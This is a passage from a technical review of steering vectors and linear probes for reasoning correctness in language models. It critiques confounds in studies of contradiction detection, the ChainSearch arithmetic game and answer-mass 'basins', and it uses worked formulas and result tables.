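A model that always writes "entailment" has $w = 1$, so success equals the correct label. The successes are then the valid inferences and the failures the invalid ones, which is how Yuan and Vlachos describe the two groups when discussing one of their control tests. Both groups would end in the same written word, so that word would have a gap of zero in the previous section's weighted sum and contribute nothing. The direction would contain whatever separates the two types of question, such as validity, the wording of the templates, or the repeated name in "Alice is married to Alice". It could also contain the difference in how strongly the model favours "entailment".

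The sign would also be wrong. A vector built this way points from contradictions towards entailments, and Yuan and Vlachos at one point write it as the entailment average minus the contradiction average. Adding it should make the model more likely to answer "entailment", yet their steered model wrote "contradiction". They use the opposite sign when they explain why steering resembles a logit bias.

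An appendix describes a different construction, which explains the sign. For Llama, both groups contained only contradiction questions. The successes were 100 questions that the model answered correctly after seeing worked examples in the prompt, and the failures were 100 that it answered incorrectly without examples. Because $t = -1$ for every question, $s = -w$ and success means writing "contradiction". This vector therefore points towards that word, which agrees with the steering results.

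If the appendix is right, the claim that the vector contains a label preference is well supported, but the usual explanation for it is mistaken, because the two groups contain the same type of question and differ in the word written. There is also a new confound, since every success came from a prompt with worked examples and every failure from one without. The direction could therefore also reflect prompt length, the presence of examples or the model's familiarity with the answer format.

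A more direct check is to compare the steering direction with the model's unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model computes a token's logit from how well that token's vector matches the last activation, so a steering direction close to the "contradiction" vector minus the "entailment" vector would be strong evidence for a word preference. Yuan and Vlachos list the agreement as "high" for three sets of labels, but they give no number and leave measuring the cosines to future work.

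Such a check can change the conclusion. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) applies this check to a vector that makes a reasoning model backtrack, often by writing "Wait". The vector from layer 10 caused backtracking without directly boosting such words. Vectors from later layers did boost them but were less effective. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), by contrast, a measure of how strongly concepts showed up in the predicted words correlated closely with how steerable they were (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models). A steering effect from a late layer, such as layer 13 of 16, could easily come from a boost to particular words, but the layer alone doesn't establish this.

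### The steering strength

Yuan and Vlachos chose a strength of 1.5 after trying several others. They write that strengths up to 0.5 were too weak to fix the contradictions, that strengths of 1 or more overrode the model's answers everywhere, and that nothing in between worked. Their table of results for steering without gating is hard to reconcile with this:

| Strength | Accuracy on the original questions | Accuracy on CLUTRR |
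|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.696 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.5 | 0.683 | 0.500 |
| 2.0 | 0.683 | 0.500 |

In an appendix they describe the perfect scores as recovery on contradiction questions. But if the table covered only contradictions, the unsteered score in the first row would be 0 rather than 0.696. If it covers all the questions, the weaker vector corrected every contradiction without causing errors on entailments, and the collapse at 1.5 came from steering too hard. The score at 1.5 doesn't fit the main result either, because if steering left only 40.4% of entailments correct, overall accuracy on the 16,384 questions could not exceed 0.584.

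Even if the perfect scores are real, they wouldn't show that the vector repaired the model's reasoning. Suppose the model favours "entailment" by 4 logits on valid inferences and by 1 on invalid ones, so it answers "entailment" to both. Adding 2 to the logit for "contradiction" makes both answers correct, and adding 5 makes the model answer "contradiction" to both. A label bias at the right strength could therefore pass Cross-Rule Transfer and count as a repair. The procedure would be more convincing if researchers ran it at every strength and compared the results with those from adding a constant to the "contradiction" logit, tuned over the same range.

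### Shuffled labels and other models

As a control, Yuan and Vlachos built another vector after assigning "success" and "failure" at random. This vector also raised accuracy on contradiction questions from 0% to 100%, while random vectors of the same length had no effect. They argue that the vector from the random assignment still lay along the label direction because the original groups coincided with the labels.

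That explanation is incomplete. Random assignment gives both groups the same expected mix of examples, so the expected difference between them is zero, but any one shuffle will leave the mix slightly uneven. With 100 examples that end in each word, the share ending in "contradiction" typically differs between the shuffled groups by about 7 percentage points. Yuan and Vlachos then scaled the vector to a fixed length, which would bring it to full strength despite its small initial size. If the activations vary mostly along the line between the two labels, the scaled vector will lie close to that line.

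Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured a similar effect. They took 128 pairs from a sycophancy dataset, reversed the difference within each pair at random, and averaged the results. The typical size of the cosine between such a vector and the original direction is roughly

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i\,(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i\,\lVert d_i \rVert},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, $u$ is the original direction scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't solve the problem. In Qwen3-14B, the formula predicted a typical cosine of 0.61 and Luo and colleagues measured 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random vectors.

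These cosines are as likely to be negative as positive, so about half of all shuffles of Yuan and Vlachos's groups should give a vector that pushes towards "entailment", which would leave the model at 0% on contradictions. Yuan and Vlachos describe only one shuffled vector. Its success is consistent with a strong label direction, but it also depended on the vector happening to point away from "entailment".

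They also transferred Llama's vector to Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct, a larger model from Alibaba. The two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so they fitted a linear map between them, using 1,000 pairs of activations from the same texts. The mapped vector raised Qwen's accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%. A map fitted on unrelated Wikipedia text worked almost as well, while a random map had no effect. The models evidently have corresponding directions, but these could represent the judgement as easily as the word.

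Qwen's own vector reduced the number of false contradictions on the entailment questions from 270 to 129 out of 500. Yuan and Vlachos interpret this as a push towards "entailment", but they also report that the vector raised Qwen's accuracy on contradiction questions from 41% to 100%, which such a push could not do.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B, the outcome label seems to have measured whether the grading program could read the model's answer. The unsteered model rarely wrote a readable answer, and scored 0%, 0% and 6% on CLUTRR, SpartQA and ProntoQA. With steering it scored 100%, 100% and 94%. Yuan and Vlachos conclude that the vector forced the model to write a label in the expected format, and that the label happened to be correct. But both answers occur in CLUTRR, so the model couldn't score 100% there by always writing the same label, and they list its steered answers as mixed. Perhaps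 the model could already solve these questions, and steering helped it write the answer in a form the program could read. Whenever a grader counts unreadable answers as failures, a direction built from outcomes may contain the answer format along with any reasoning.

### Three proposed remedies

Yuan and Vlachos name three ways to remove the label from the direction but report no results for any of them. They did try replacing the difference of means with the main axis of variation in the activations. That vector reduced accuracy on entailments to 44.2%, so averaging did not cause the collapse.

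One remedy is to balance the successes and failures by type of question, much like comparing arithmetic problems of equal difficulty. A complete version needs correct and incorrect answers to both types. The correct answer is "entailment" in one half and "contradiction" in the other, so the word cancels out if both halves have equal weight. The recipe in the appendix amounts to the contradiction half alone, so the word doesn't cancel. Llama's unaided answers couldn't have supplied the rest, because it recognised no contradictions and made only about 30 errors on entailments. Qwen-3.5-4B-Instruct would be a better subject, since it recognised 78% of entailments and 47% of contradictions on the largest set.

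Another remedy is to remove the part of the vector that lies along the unembedding directions of the labels. Gao and colleagues tried something close to this on their dataset of social norms, removing the part of each direction that most affected the logits of the answer letters. That part made up 15.4% of the direction's squared length but accounted for 96.3% of its effect on the old letters. Removing it almost eliminated that effect, but the remainder didn't steer any better towards the intended meaning.

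The last proposal is to swap the labels in the templates, so that the same word goes with different logical structures. Gao and colleagues also tested a version of this, averaging the directions from all six assignments of letters to meanings. With the averaged direction, Llama and Gemma switched from following the letter to following the meaning, while Mistral still followed the letter slightly more. But this direction did not help the models judge individual cases. The models were given pairs of situations that differed in one relevant detail, such as whether the person cooking on a boat was a chef or an engineer. They ranked these pairs correctly 0.25 to 0.73 percentage points less often than with random vectors, depending on the answer format.

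## Arithmetic search, where correct reasoning can be read but not steered

In the contradiction task, all the failures had the same right answer, so a vector could fix them by favouring one word. That can't happen in a task where each problem needs its own answer. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) created such a task, an arithmetic game called ChainSearch, and trained a small model to play it. They could predict from the model's activations whether it would succeed, but steering with the resulting directions didn't make it succeed more often.

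### The game and the model

ChainSearch is based on the numbers round of the television show *Countdown*. The player gets six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. Each move replaces two numbers with their sum, difference, product or quotient. Every result must be a positive whole number, and the player doesn't have to use all six numbers. For example, a player can reach 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75.

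The model writes out its search as text, called a trace. When it abandons a sequence of operations, it writes BACK and restores an earlier set of numbers. When it reaches the target, it writes SUCCESS and then the full expression, here ((10 × 50) − 75), which the researchers grade.

Nwadike and colleagues trained the four-layer, 3-million-parameter model from scratch, first on 6.9 million random searches and then on about 808,000 purposeful ones, which they generated with a standard search algorithm and rules of thumb from human players. The model then solved 71% of new problems, which left enough failures to compare with the successes. Its small size also made it practical to test many steering vectors, since the model has to generate its solutions again for each test.

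The researchers had the model write 115,367 further traces. They used 83,354 to build directions, 15,899 to choose settings and 16,114 for testing. They kept all traces with the same target number in the same set, because puzzles with the same target often share a solution.

### Two labels and three kinds of direction

Nwadike and colleagues used two outcome labels. Final-answer correctness is whether the final expression equals the target, so every position in a trace gets the same label. Reachability is whether the current numbers can still produce the target without backtracking, so it can change with each move. Suppose a player aiming for 425 computes 75 − 50 = 25, then 25 − 10 = 15, then 15 − 10 = 5. This leaves 3, 5 and 6, which can't make anything above 90. A trace can pass through several such dead ends and still finish correctly.

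Their example of a dead end is wrong. They write that 425 cannot be reached after 6 × 75 = 450, which leaves 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450. It can be reached, because 10 ÷ 10 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 50 ÷ 2 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. The error may be only in the text, but if the labelling program also missed such routes, some of the reachability labels are wrong. The final-answer labels are unaffected, because checking them only requires evaluating an expression.

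The researchers built directions from the weights of a trained probe, from the difference of means between positive and negative examples, and by optimising a vector directly. The third method needs no contrast set. A program adds a vector to the activations, measures the model's probability for a correct final expression, and adjusts the vector step by step to raise that probability. The researchers applied all three methods at many places in the model, including its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens.

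### Reading success from the activations

To measure how well a probe distinguishes successes from failures, the researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If $s$ is the probe's score, $h^{+}$ the activation from a randomly chosen success and $h^{-}$ one from a randomly chosen failure, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\left(s(h^{+}) > s(h^{-})\right).$$

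An AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing gives, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC for final-answer correctness was well above 0.5 early in the trace and reached about 0.94 by the end. The curve was almost the same when the researchers left out traces with more than eight BACKs, so unusually long searches don't explain the rise.

The late figure is weak evidence that the probe detects correct reasoning. By the end of a trace the model has either produced the target number or failed to, so a probe could score well just by detecting whether the target is among the current numbers. Early in the trace, the probe may be responding to the puzzle's difficulty. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe on the last token of a programming prompt can predict whether the code will be correct, even after a correction for prompt length. The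 model has written no reasoning at that point, so the probe can't be detecting the quality of that reasoning.

The two labels also gave different directions. At attention heads, where they agreed best, the difference-of-means vectors for reachability and final-answer correctness had a cosine of around 0.5, so only about a quarter of either vector's squared length lies along the other. Some disagreement is natural, since a solvable position doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The reachability direction may also be confounded with how many numbers are left. Every puzzle starts out solvable, and going back usually restores a solvable position, so solvable positions probably tend to have more numbers left.

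### Steering towards success

Nwadike and colleagues tested each steering setting on 256 or 512 unseen problems, with and without the vector. Adding the difference of means at selected attention heads corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 4 correct answers wrong. The optimised vector corrected 5 and made 3 wrong, and the probe's weights, applied at all 22 heads, corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. Steering at random heads worked about as well as steering at heads chosen for how well they separated successes from failures, and reversing a direction didn't consistently reverse its effect. Steering before every move changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

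The vectors changed the length of the model's traces and how often it backtracked, but none of the methods consistently improved its answers or its next moves.

Steering with the difference of means gave a net gain of one problem in 256, or 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +3 points. This rules out a large gain at this setting, but not a small one. The researchers compared steering strengths on only 16 problems each, too few to find the best strength reliably.

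They included the optimised vector as a control, to test whether steering fails because of how researchers usually construct the vector or because adding any fixed vector doesn't help. Its failure is fairly weak evidence against fixed steering vectors in general, because the optimisation doesn't reward a better search. It only raises the probability of a correct expression after the model's original search, which it leaves unchanged. Where that search never found a solution, the vector would have to produce an answer that the preceding text doesn't contain.

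### Why a readable outcome may give no lever

A probe can predict success from any signal that accompanies it, but steering with that signal helps only if the signal causes success. Late in a ChainSearch trace, the target appears among the numbers as a result of a good search. Adding the signal for the target's presence earlier might make the model write SUCCESS too soon, but it wouldn't supply the missing moves.

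The moves that help also differ between puzzles. With 1, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 100, adding 1 to 100 solves the puzzle at once if the target is 101, while multiplying 9 by 100 solves it if the target is 900. A vector that simply favoured addition would help with one and hinder the other. Suppose the most useful change for problem $q$ is $u_q = c + e_q$, where $c$ is common to all problems and $e_q$ is particular to one. Averaging over $n$ problems gives

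$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_q u_q = c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_q e_q .$$

If the particular parts point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel in the average. If $c$ is also small, the average will have little effect, even if each $u_q$ works well on its own problem.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found this pattern in two much larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 reasoning tasks. They recorded activations while a model reasoned step by step, then told it to answer the same question directly, with the activation at the end of the prompt replaced by one of the recorded ones. They labelled the recorded activation "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Probes separated the two kinds with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, and a probe trained on one task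 usually did better than chance on another.

For each question, they then took the average recovering activation minus half the average failed one, and rotated the activation at the end of the direct prompt to point in that direction. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. With these directions averaged over all the questions in a task, accuracy was 46% and 50%, no better than without intervention.

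Building each question's direction required its correct answer, so on some tasks the vector may just encode that answer. On arithmetic it probably encodes something else, because the model still wrote out intermediate steps. The test of the averaged direction also disrupted the activation more than ordinary steering would, because rotating the activation all the way replaces whatever it held about the particular question, while adding a vector leaves that in place. Liu's failed attempts to correct medical answers don't have this limitation, because they included steering with an added vector.

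A property of a problem can be readable from a model's activations without being useful for steering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) trained a probe for the difficulty of programming problems on the activations of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, then steered along the probe's direction by up to three standard deviations either way. The reasoning stayed between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens long, as it did when they steered with a random vector of the same magnitude or one perpendicular to the probe's direction. Steering along the probe's direction also had no distinctive effect on the path the activations followed during the reasoning, although the directness of that path is related to difficulty in this model.

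They didn't report accuracy for this test, so the result doesn't contradict Lugoloobi and Russell, who improved a small mathematics model's accuracy by steering it towards "easier". But that model's answers also became shorter, which didn't happen here, so the effect of a difficulty direction may depend on the model or the kind of problem. Gjølbye and colleagues also erased the difficulty signal and found the same relation between difficulty and path. This is weaker evidence, because they erased the signal only from recorded activations and never ran the model on the altered activations.

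### What correct and incorrect traces differ in

Even if correct reasoning has causes that are common to many problems, a contrast between successes and failures mixes them together. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, had GPT-4.1 score traces for 28 elements of reasoning, each from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). They compared 15 models on 30 problems that needed no special expertise. After an adjustment for length, correct traces scored higher on most elements, and several of the gaps were large:

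| Element | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|
| Checking individual steps | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Picking out relevant details | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| Reasoning forward from known facts | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Breaking the problem into parts | 1.62 | 1.13 |

A difference of means between correct and incorrect traces would probably mix all of these, with checking as only one part. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers and could have favoured traces that looked careful, which may partly explain the size of the gaps.

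The same element of reasoning can accompany success on some problems and failure on others. On these 30 problems, backtracking was more common in correct traces (0.34 against 0.13). Li and colleagues found that it went with failure on problems with a fixed procedure, such as solving an equation. A success direction built from the 30 problems would therefore tend to encourage backtracking, while one built from equations would tend to discourage it. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) analyzed 500 traces from five models and found that a larger share of exploration also predicted wrong answers. One possible explanation is that models explore more when they are stuck, in which case suppressing exploration wouldn't necessarily help them.

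Hedging is another example. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared correct and wrong traces with the length, problem and model held fixed. On visual puzzles, the wrong traces contained 0.43 more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters. On a test of reasoning about relations, the wrong traces instead had a rate of repeated five-word sequences that was 7.4 percentage points higher, though this result rests on only five to eight errors per model. Steering towards success on the visual puzzles might make a model sound more certain without making it any better at them.

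These differences also vary between models. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compares correct and wrong traces that the same model wrote for matched problems. Wrong traces from OLMo2-13B were shorter and contained less checking than correct ones, but in Llama these differences were small or reversed.

Another weakness of the outcome label is that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The mismatch may be rare in capable models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 237 traces, of which 24 contained a reasoning error but ended in the right answer, and only two of those 24 lacked a valid argument for the answer. The mismatch can be much worse elsewhere. In one case from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model worked through quantities of canned food and then correctly answered 11 to a question about a shark's bones. Sorting by final answer would count that trace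 as a success.

### Steering a named habit

Researchers have had more success when they steered a particular habit. Nwadike and colleagues cite *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which improved accuracy by suppressing excessive reflection and switching between approaches, and a 2026 study by Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues with a similar result. Nwadike and colleagues also cite Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), who used steering to control backtracking and expressions of uncertainty, but do not credit that study with improving accuracy.

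The directions in these studies represent what a passage of reasoning does, such as reflecting on an earlier step, whether or not the answer is right. A model can reflect more or less on almost any problem, so one vector can have a similar effect on many of them. Whether that effect is useful depends on the model's starting point. *SEAL* improved accuracy by reducing reflection, while reflective cues helped in the experiment by Chang and colleagues, where the working contained an error for the model to find.

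Reducing reflection may also raise accuracy by letting the model finish within the token limit. When Nwadike and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, 56.7% of its traces exceeded 10,000 tokens. Under a 10,000-token limit, a vector that only shortened the reasoning could raise the score because more traces would reach an answer. Comparing accuracy at several limits would help separate this effect from better reasoning.

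Nwadike and colleagues argue that if steering a habit can improve accuracy, a direction optimised for correctness should produce the same improvement. This would follow if their model had a harmful habit and the optimisation rewarded correcting it. But the ChainSearch model learned from purposeful searches and may not have backtracked too much. The optimisation also held the search fixed, so it couldn't have rewarded a change in how often the model backtracked. The null result in ChainSearch is therefore compatible with the gains from steering habits.

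Prompting experiments provide some evidence that the habits found in successful traces can help cause success. Li, Kargupta and colleagues turned the typical order of steps in successful traces into written instructions for each type of problem. The instructions raised accuracy by an average of 5.3 percentage points in the five strongest of their 15 models, but lowered it by an average of 3.6 points in the five weakest. Unlike a fixed vector, the instructions explained how to carry out each step for the given type of problem.

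But a direction for a habit may not carry over to another model. Gjølbye and colleagues built directions for habits such as verification and changing strategy in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, then mapped them into the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Steering that model with four of the mapped directions had no consistent effect on its accuracy or on how often it showed the habits. The mapping may have failed, since most of the mapped directions were almost unrelated to their intended habits.

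### From 3 million parameters to billions

Because Nwadike and colleagues used a small model trained on one game, they knew everything it had learned from and could rule out memorised test questions. They could also search far more positions, components and steering strengths than would be practical in a large model. They found that a direction can predict success well without being able to produce it.

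It provides much less evidence about whether a useful direction exists in large models. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 2,000 times as many parameters and learned from text on many subjects. A model trained only on number puzzles is unlikely to form a general concept of careful reasoning, separate from the moves of the game. Size can also matter, since Marks and Tegmark found a common truth direction only in the larger model.

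In the studies by Liu and by Mehrafarin and Konstas, directions shared across questions also failed to improve answers in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. This makes it less likely that the ChainSearch result is due only to the model's tiny size. Those larger models are still small by current standards, and neither study tested the largest ones.

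## Correct and wrong answers, where the direction follows the model's own preference

In an answer-labelled contrast set, the experimenter supplies the correct and wrong answers, but the model still assigns a higher probability to one of them. On questions the model can answer, that is usually the correct one. A direction from wrong answers to correct ones may therefore point towards whichever answer the model would have given anyway.

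In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Manjiang Yu and colleagues separated the questions on which a model prefers the correct answer from those on which it prefers a wrong one. The labels meant the same thing in both sets, but the resulting directions changed with the model's preference.

### The mass of an answer

A model can give the same answer in many different wordings. Yu and colleagues define an answer's mass as the total probability of all the continuations that give it. Suppose a model asked for 17 × 24 would write one of four texts:

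| Continuation | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "398" | 398 | 0.30 |
| "408" | 408 | 0.25 |
| "17 × 24 = 408" | 408 | 0.20 |
| "It is 418" | 418 | 0.25 |

The most probable single text is "398", but 408 has the largest mass, at 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. If $B_q(a)$ is the set of continuations of question $q$ that give answer $a$ (its "basin"), the mass is

$$m_q(a) = \sum_{y \in B_q(a)} P(y \mid q) .$$

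The concentration, which is the sum of the squared masses, measures how consistently the model answers. It equals the probability that two independent attempts give the same answer, here 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.25² ≈ 0.36, and reaches 1 when the model always gives the same answer.

The hypothesis has one part for the moment before an answer and one for the moment after. At the last token of the question, activations should lie further along a certain direction the more concentrated the model's answers are. At the last token of an answer, they should lie further along another direction the more mass that answer has. Both directions should be the same for every question. With $\bar h_q(a)$ for the average activation at the end of answer $a$, and $w$ for the second direction, the claim is that

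$$w \cdot \left(\bar h_q(a) - \bar h_q(b)\right) > 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad m_q(a) > m_q(b) .$$

Correctness doesn't appear in this formula. If the hypothesis holds, a "correctness" direction works only where the correct answers have more mass.

For school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the researchers estimated the masses by sampling 64 answers per question. Elsewhere they used multiple-choice questions, compared the logits of the option letters, and averaged over different orders of the options so that a preference for a particular letter would largely cancel. The multiple-choice masses describe the model's preference among the listed answers, which may differ from what it would write without a list.

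The main experiments used four pre-trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, two from Qwen2.5 and two from Gemma 3. Before the model answered, a probe could tell which of two GSM8K questions had the more concentrated answers 75% to 78% of the time. The range was 63% to 74% on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and 63% to 70% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety. The probe therefore did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but it still made many errors. This result could help explain why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could predict success from a question alone, since a model is often right when its answers are concentrated.

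### Agreement and conflict

To study the moment after an answer, Yu and colleagues paired correct and wrong answers to the same question, always labelling the correct one positive. They trained one probe on the pairs in which the correct answer's mass exceeded the wrong answer's by the most (called agreement here) and another on the pairs in which the wrong answer's mass was furthest ahead (conflict). They tested both probes on the same new questions, taking each probe's highest-scoring option as its answer.

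The baseline picked the option whose text had the highest average log-probability per token. The probe trained on agreement pairs beat this baseline, and the probe trained on conflict pairs fell below it, with all four models on all three datasets: ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions), BBQ and SafetyBench.

The weighted sum shows why changing the pairs could have this effect. Let $t$ be a vector for correctness, $p$ a vector for the model's preference, and $g$ the average size of the preference gap. If the gap is equally large in both conditions and nothing else differs, the two differences of means are

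$$v_{\text{agree}} = t + g\,p, \qquad v_{\text{conflict}} = t - g\,p .$$

When $t$ and $p$ are perpendicular, these two directions are also perpendicular if $gp$ is as long as $t$. If $gp$ is three times as long, their cosine is −0.8, so they point in mostly opposite directions even though both sets have correct labels. Averaging the two cancels the preference and leaves $t$, which may be zero.

The twelve results are weaker than a full reversal, because accuracy can fall below the baseline and still be above chance. With Qwen2.5-7B, the baseline answered 50% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, while guessing would get 25%. The most extreme conflicts may also include dataset errors. If an answer labeled correct is false and the model rightly rejects it, even a perfect truth direction would point away from the label.

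The effect was weaker when the models wrote their own solutions to GSM8K problems. Agreement pairs still gave better probes than conflict pairs with all four models, but with the smaller Gemma model both probes beat the baseline. In a further test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote 128 solutions to each problem. In the conflict pairs, the correct answer appeared in an average of 26 solutions and the wrong one in 102. A probe trained on these pairs still chose a correct solution for 70.7% of 188 new problems, compared with 78.7% for the probe trained on agreement pairs. A probe that had only learned to prefer rare answers would fail on every problem the model usually solves, so this one had probably also learned something about correctness.

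### Learning from wrong answers alone

If preference organises these directions, a probe shouldn't need any correct answers to learn from. Yu and colleagues took 100 questions and trained a probe to distinguish the wrong answer with the most mass from the wrong answer with the least. They then used it to choose among all the options on new questions. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

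| Model | ARC-Challenge, baseline | ARC-Challenge, probe | SafetyBench, baseline | SafetyBench, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0 | 78.0 | 55.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4 | 81.0 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6 | 69.7 | 45.0 | 53.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4 | 83.3 | 51.7 | 66.7 |

With Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a probe trained on pairs with large mass gaps that could include correct answers reached 79.4%, so excluding correct answers from the other probe's training pairs lowered its score only a little. The simplest explanation is that both probes learned which answers the model prefers, and that the preferred answer is usually correct.

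Wrong answers can be wrong to different degrees, however. For 17 × 24, 398 is closer than 12, and a wrong option in a science question may be partly right. If the model favours the more nearly correct of two wrong answers, a probe for degrees of correctness could also pass this test. Mass also explains only part of the ranking. The probes trained on wrong answers ordered 80% to 83% of ARC-Challenge pairs and 69% to 74% of SafetyBench pairs correctly by mass, compared with 50% for guessing.

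### One vector with opposite effects

Yu and colleagues tested steering in Gemma-3-4B on BBQ and SafetyBench. For each dataset, they subtracted the activations at the end of each wrong answer from those at the end of the correct one, then averaged the differences. They used only agreement pairs, in which the model preferred the correct answer (100 for BBQ and 300 for SafetyBench), so correctness and preference always coincided, much as label and outcome do in the label-outcome confound. They then added the resulting vector, scaled to at most a tenth of its size, about halfway up the model and measured the change in each answer's average log-probability per token.

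On both datasets, steering favoured the correct answer on new questions where the model already leaned towards it, but the same vector with the same sign favoured the wrong answer on conflict questions. A boost to one word can't easily explain this, because the answers were full texts that varied from question to question.

The vector seems to have strengthened the model's existing preferences. Suppose each question has two answers, and steering doubles the odds of the one the model prefers. The probability of the correct answer might then rise from 60% to 75% when the model prefers it, and fall from 40% to 25% when it doesn't. If the model prefers the correct answer on 80% of a test's questions, and its answers are sampled from these probabilities, its average accuracy would rise from 56% to 65%. A researcher could mistake this for an increase in truthfulness, even though the vector would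 also have strengthened every preference for a wrong answer. If the model always gave its preferred answer, its accuracy would stay at 80%, because steering would never change which answer it prefers.

A norm-matched random direction would be a useful control, because disturbing a model might lower the probability of unlikely answers more than that of likely ones, whatever the vector represents. The evidence comes from one small model and weak steering, so the results might differ with larger models or stronger steering.

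Earlier work found that a fixed vector can steer the model the wrong way on some inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) calls this anti-steerability and reports that it affects almost half of the inputs in many datasets. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found it in 29% to 43% of inputs, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. The model's prior preference may explain some of these cases. The 2024 study points to another cause, since steerability varied with whether the target option was A or B, even though the vectors were built from data balanced between the two letters.

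Yu and colleagues also tested how the vector depends on its source pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, they averaged 80 correct-minus-wrong differences from agreement pairs and, separately, 80 from conflict pairs. The two averages pointed in nearly opposite directions on all three multiple-choice datasets.

They observed this in a two-dimensional projection from principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which the data vary most. That method could exaggerate the reversal. A correctness component $t$ common to all the differences wouldn't vary, so the projection could leave it out and show only the part that changes sign. The cosine between the two full vectors would be a better measure.

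The differences from pairs with larger mass gaps were longer and agreed more closely in direction, and both properties made the steering vectors longer. Much of the extra steering strength disappeared when the researchers gave the vectors the same length. Scaling each pair's difference to the same length before averaging barely changed the vector's direction, so in these data a few very long differences did not determine it.

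### Whether a preference is a belief

A defender of truth directions can reply that a model can represent the truth only as far as it has learned it. If the model is mistaken and so prefers a wrong answer, a direction for what it represents as true should favour that answer too. On this view, Yu and colleagues found a belief direction and tested it on false beliefs.

There is a philosophical account that supports this reply. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, define a model's credence, or strength of belief, in a proposition $p$ from its replies to the question "Is it the case that $p$?" With $as(p)$ for the total probability of replies that assent and $ds(p)$ for that of replies that dissent,

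$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)} .$$

If replies meaning "yes" have a total probability of 0.6 and replies meaning "no" have 0.2, the credence in "yes" is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. These totals are answer masses, so by this definition a direction that follows answer mass on yes-or-no questions also follows belief.

But Hofweber and colleagues also argue that purely pre-trained models generally have no beliefs. A state counts as a belief only if it is defective when false, and in pre-training a model's internal states only need to help predict text. Fine-tuning for truthfulness could change that, but the main experiments on answer mass used models without such fine-tuning. The definition also covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its replies, so it fails for a model that can lie.

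Both readings predict the same result on the conflict questions, so those questions can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ when a model can answer a question correctly but is led to give another answer. A researcher could keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, then add the steering vector while instructing the model to answer wrongly. Adding the vector should still make the correct answer more likely if it represents belief, but should make the wrong answer more likely if it represents the answer the model is inclined to give.

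Questions without a true answer would also help. A model may strongly prefer one name for a cat without taking it to be the true name, so a vector that strengthened this preference as well would be hard to describe as a belief. (Questions about what a character in a story believes are different again, because the correct answer can be a false statement about the world.)

Yu and colleagues did not run these tests, but several studies have made similar comparisons with probes. Marks and Tegmark included statements where the true ones tended to be less probable than the false ones, along with a control set of non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. They used these to argue that their truth directions did not merely separate probable from improbable text. That rules out one simple confound, but a text's probability is not the same as a preference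 between two answers.

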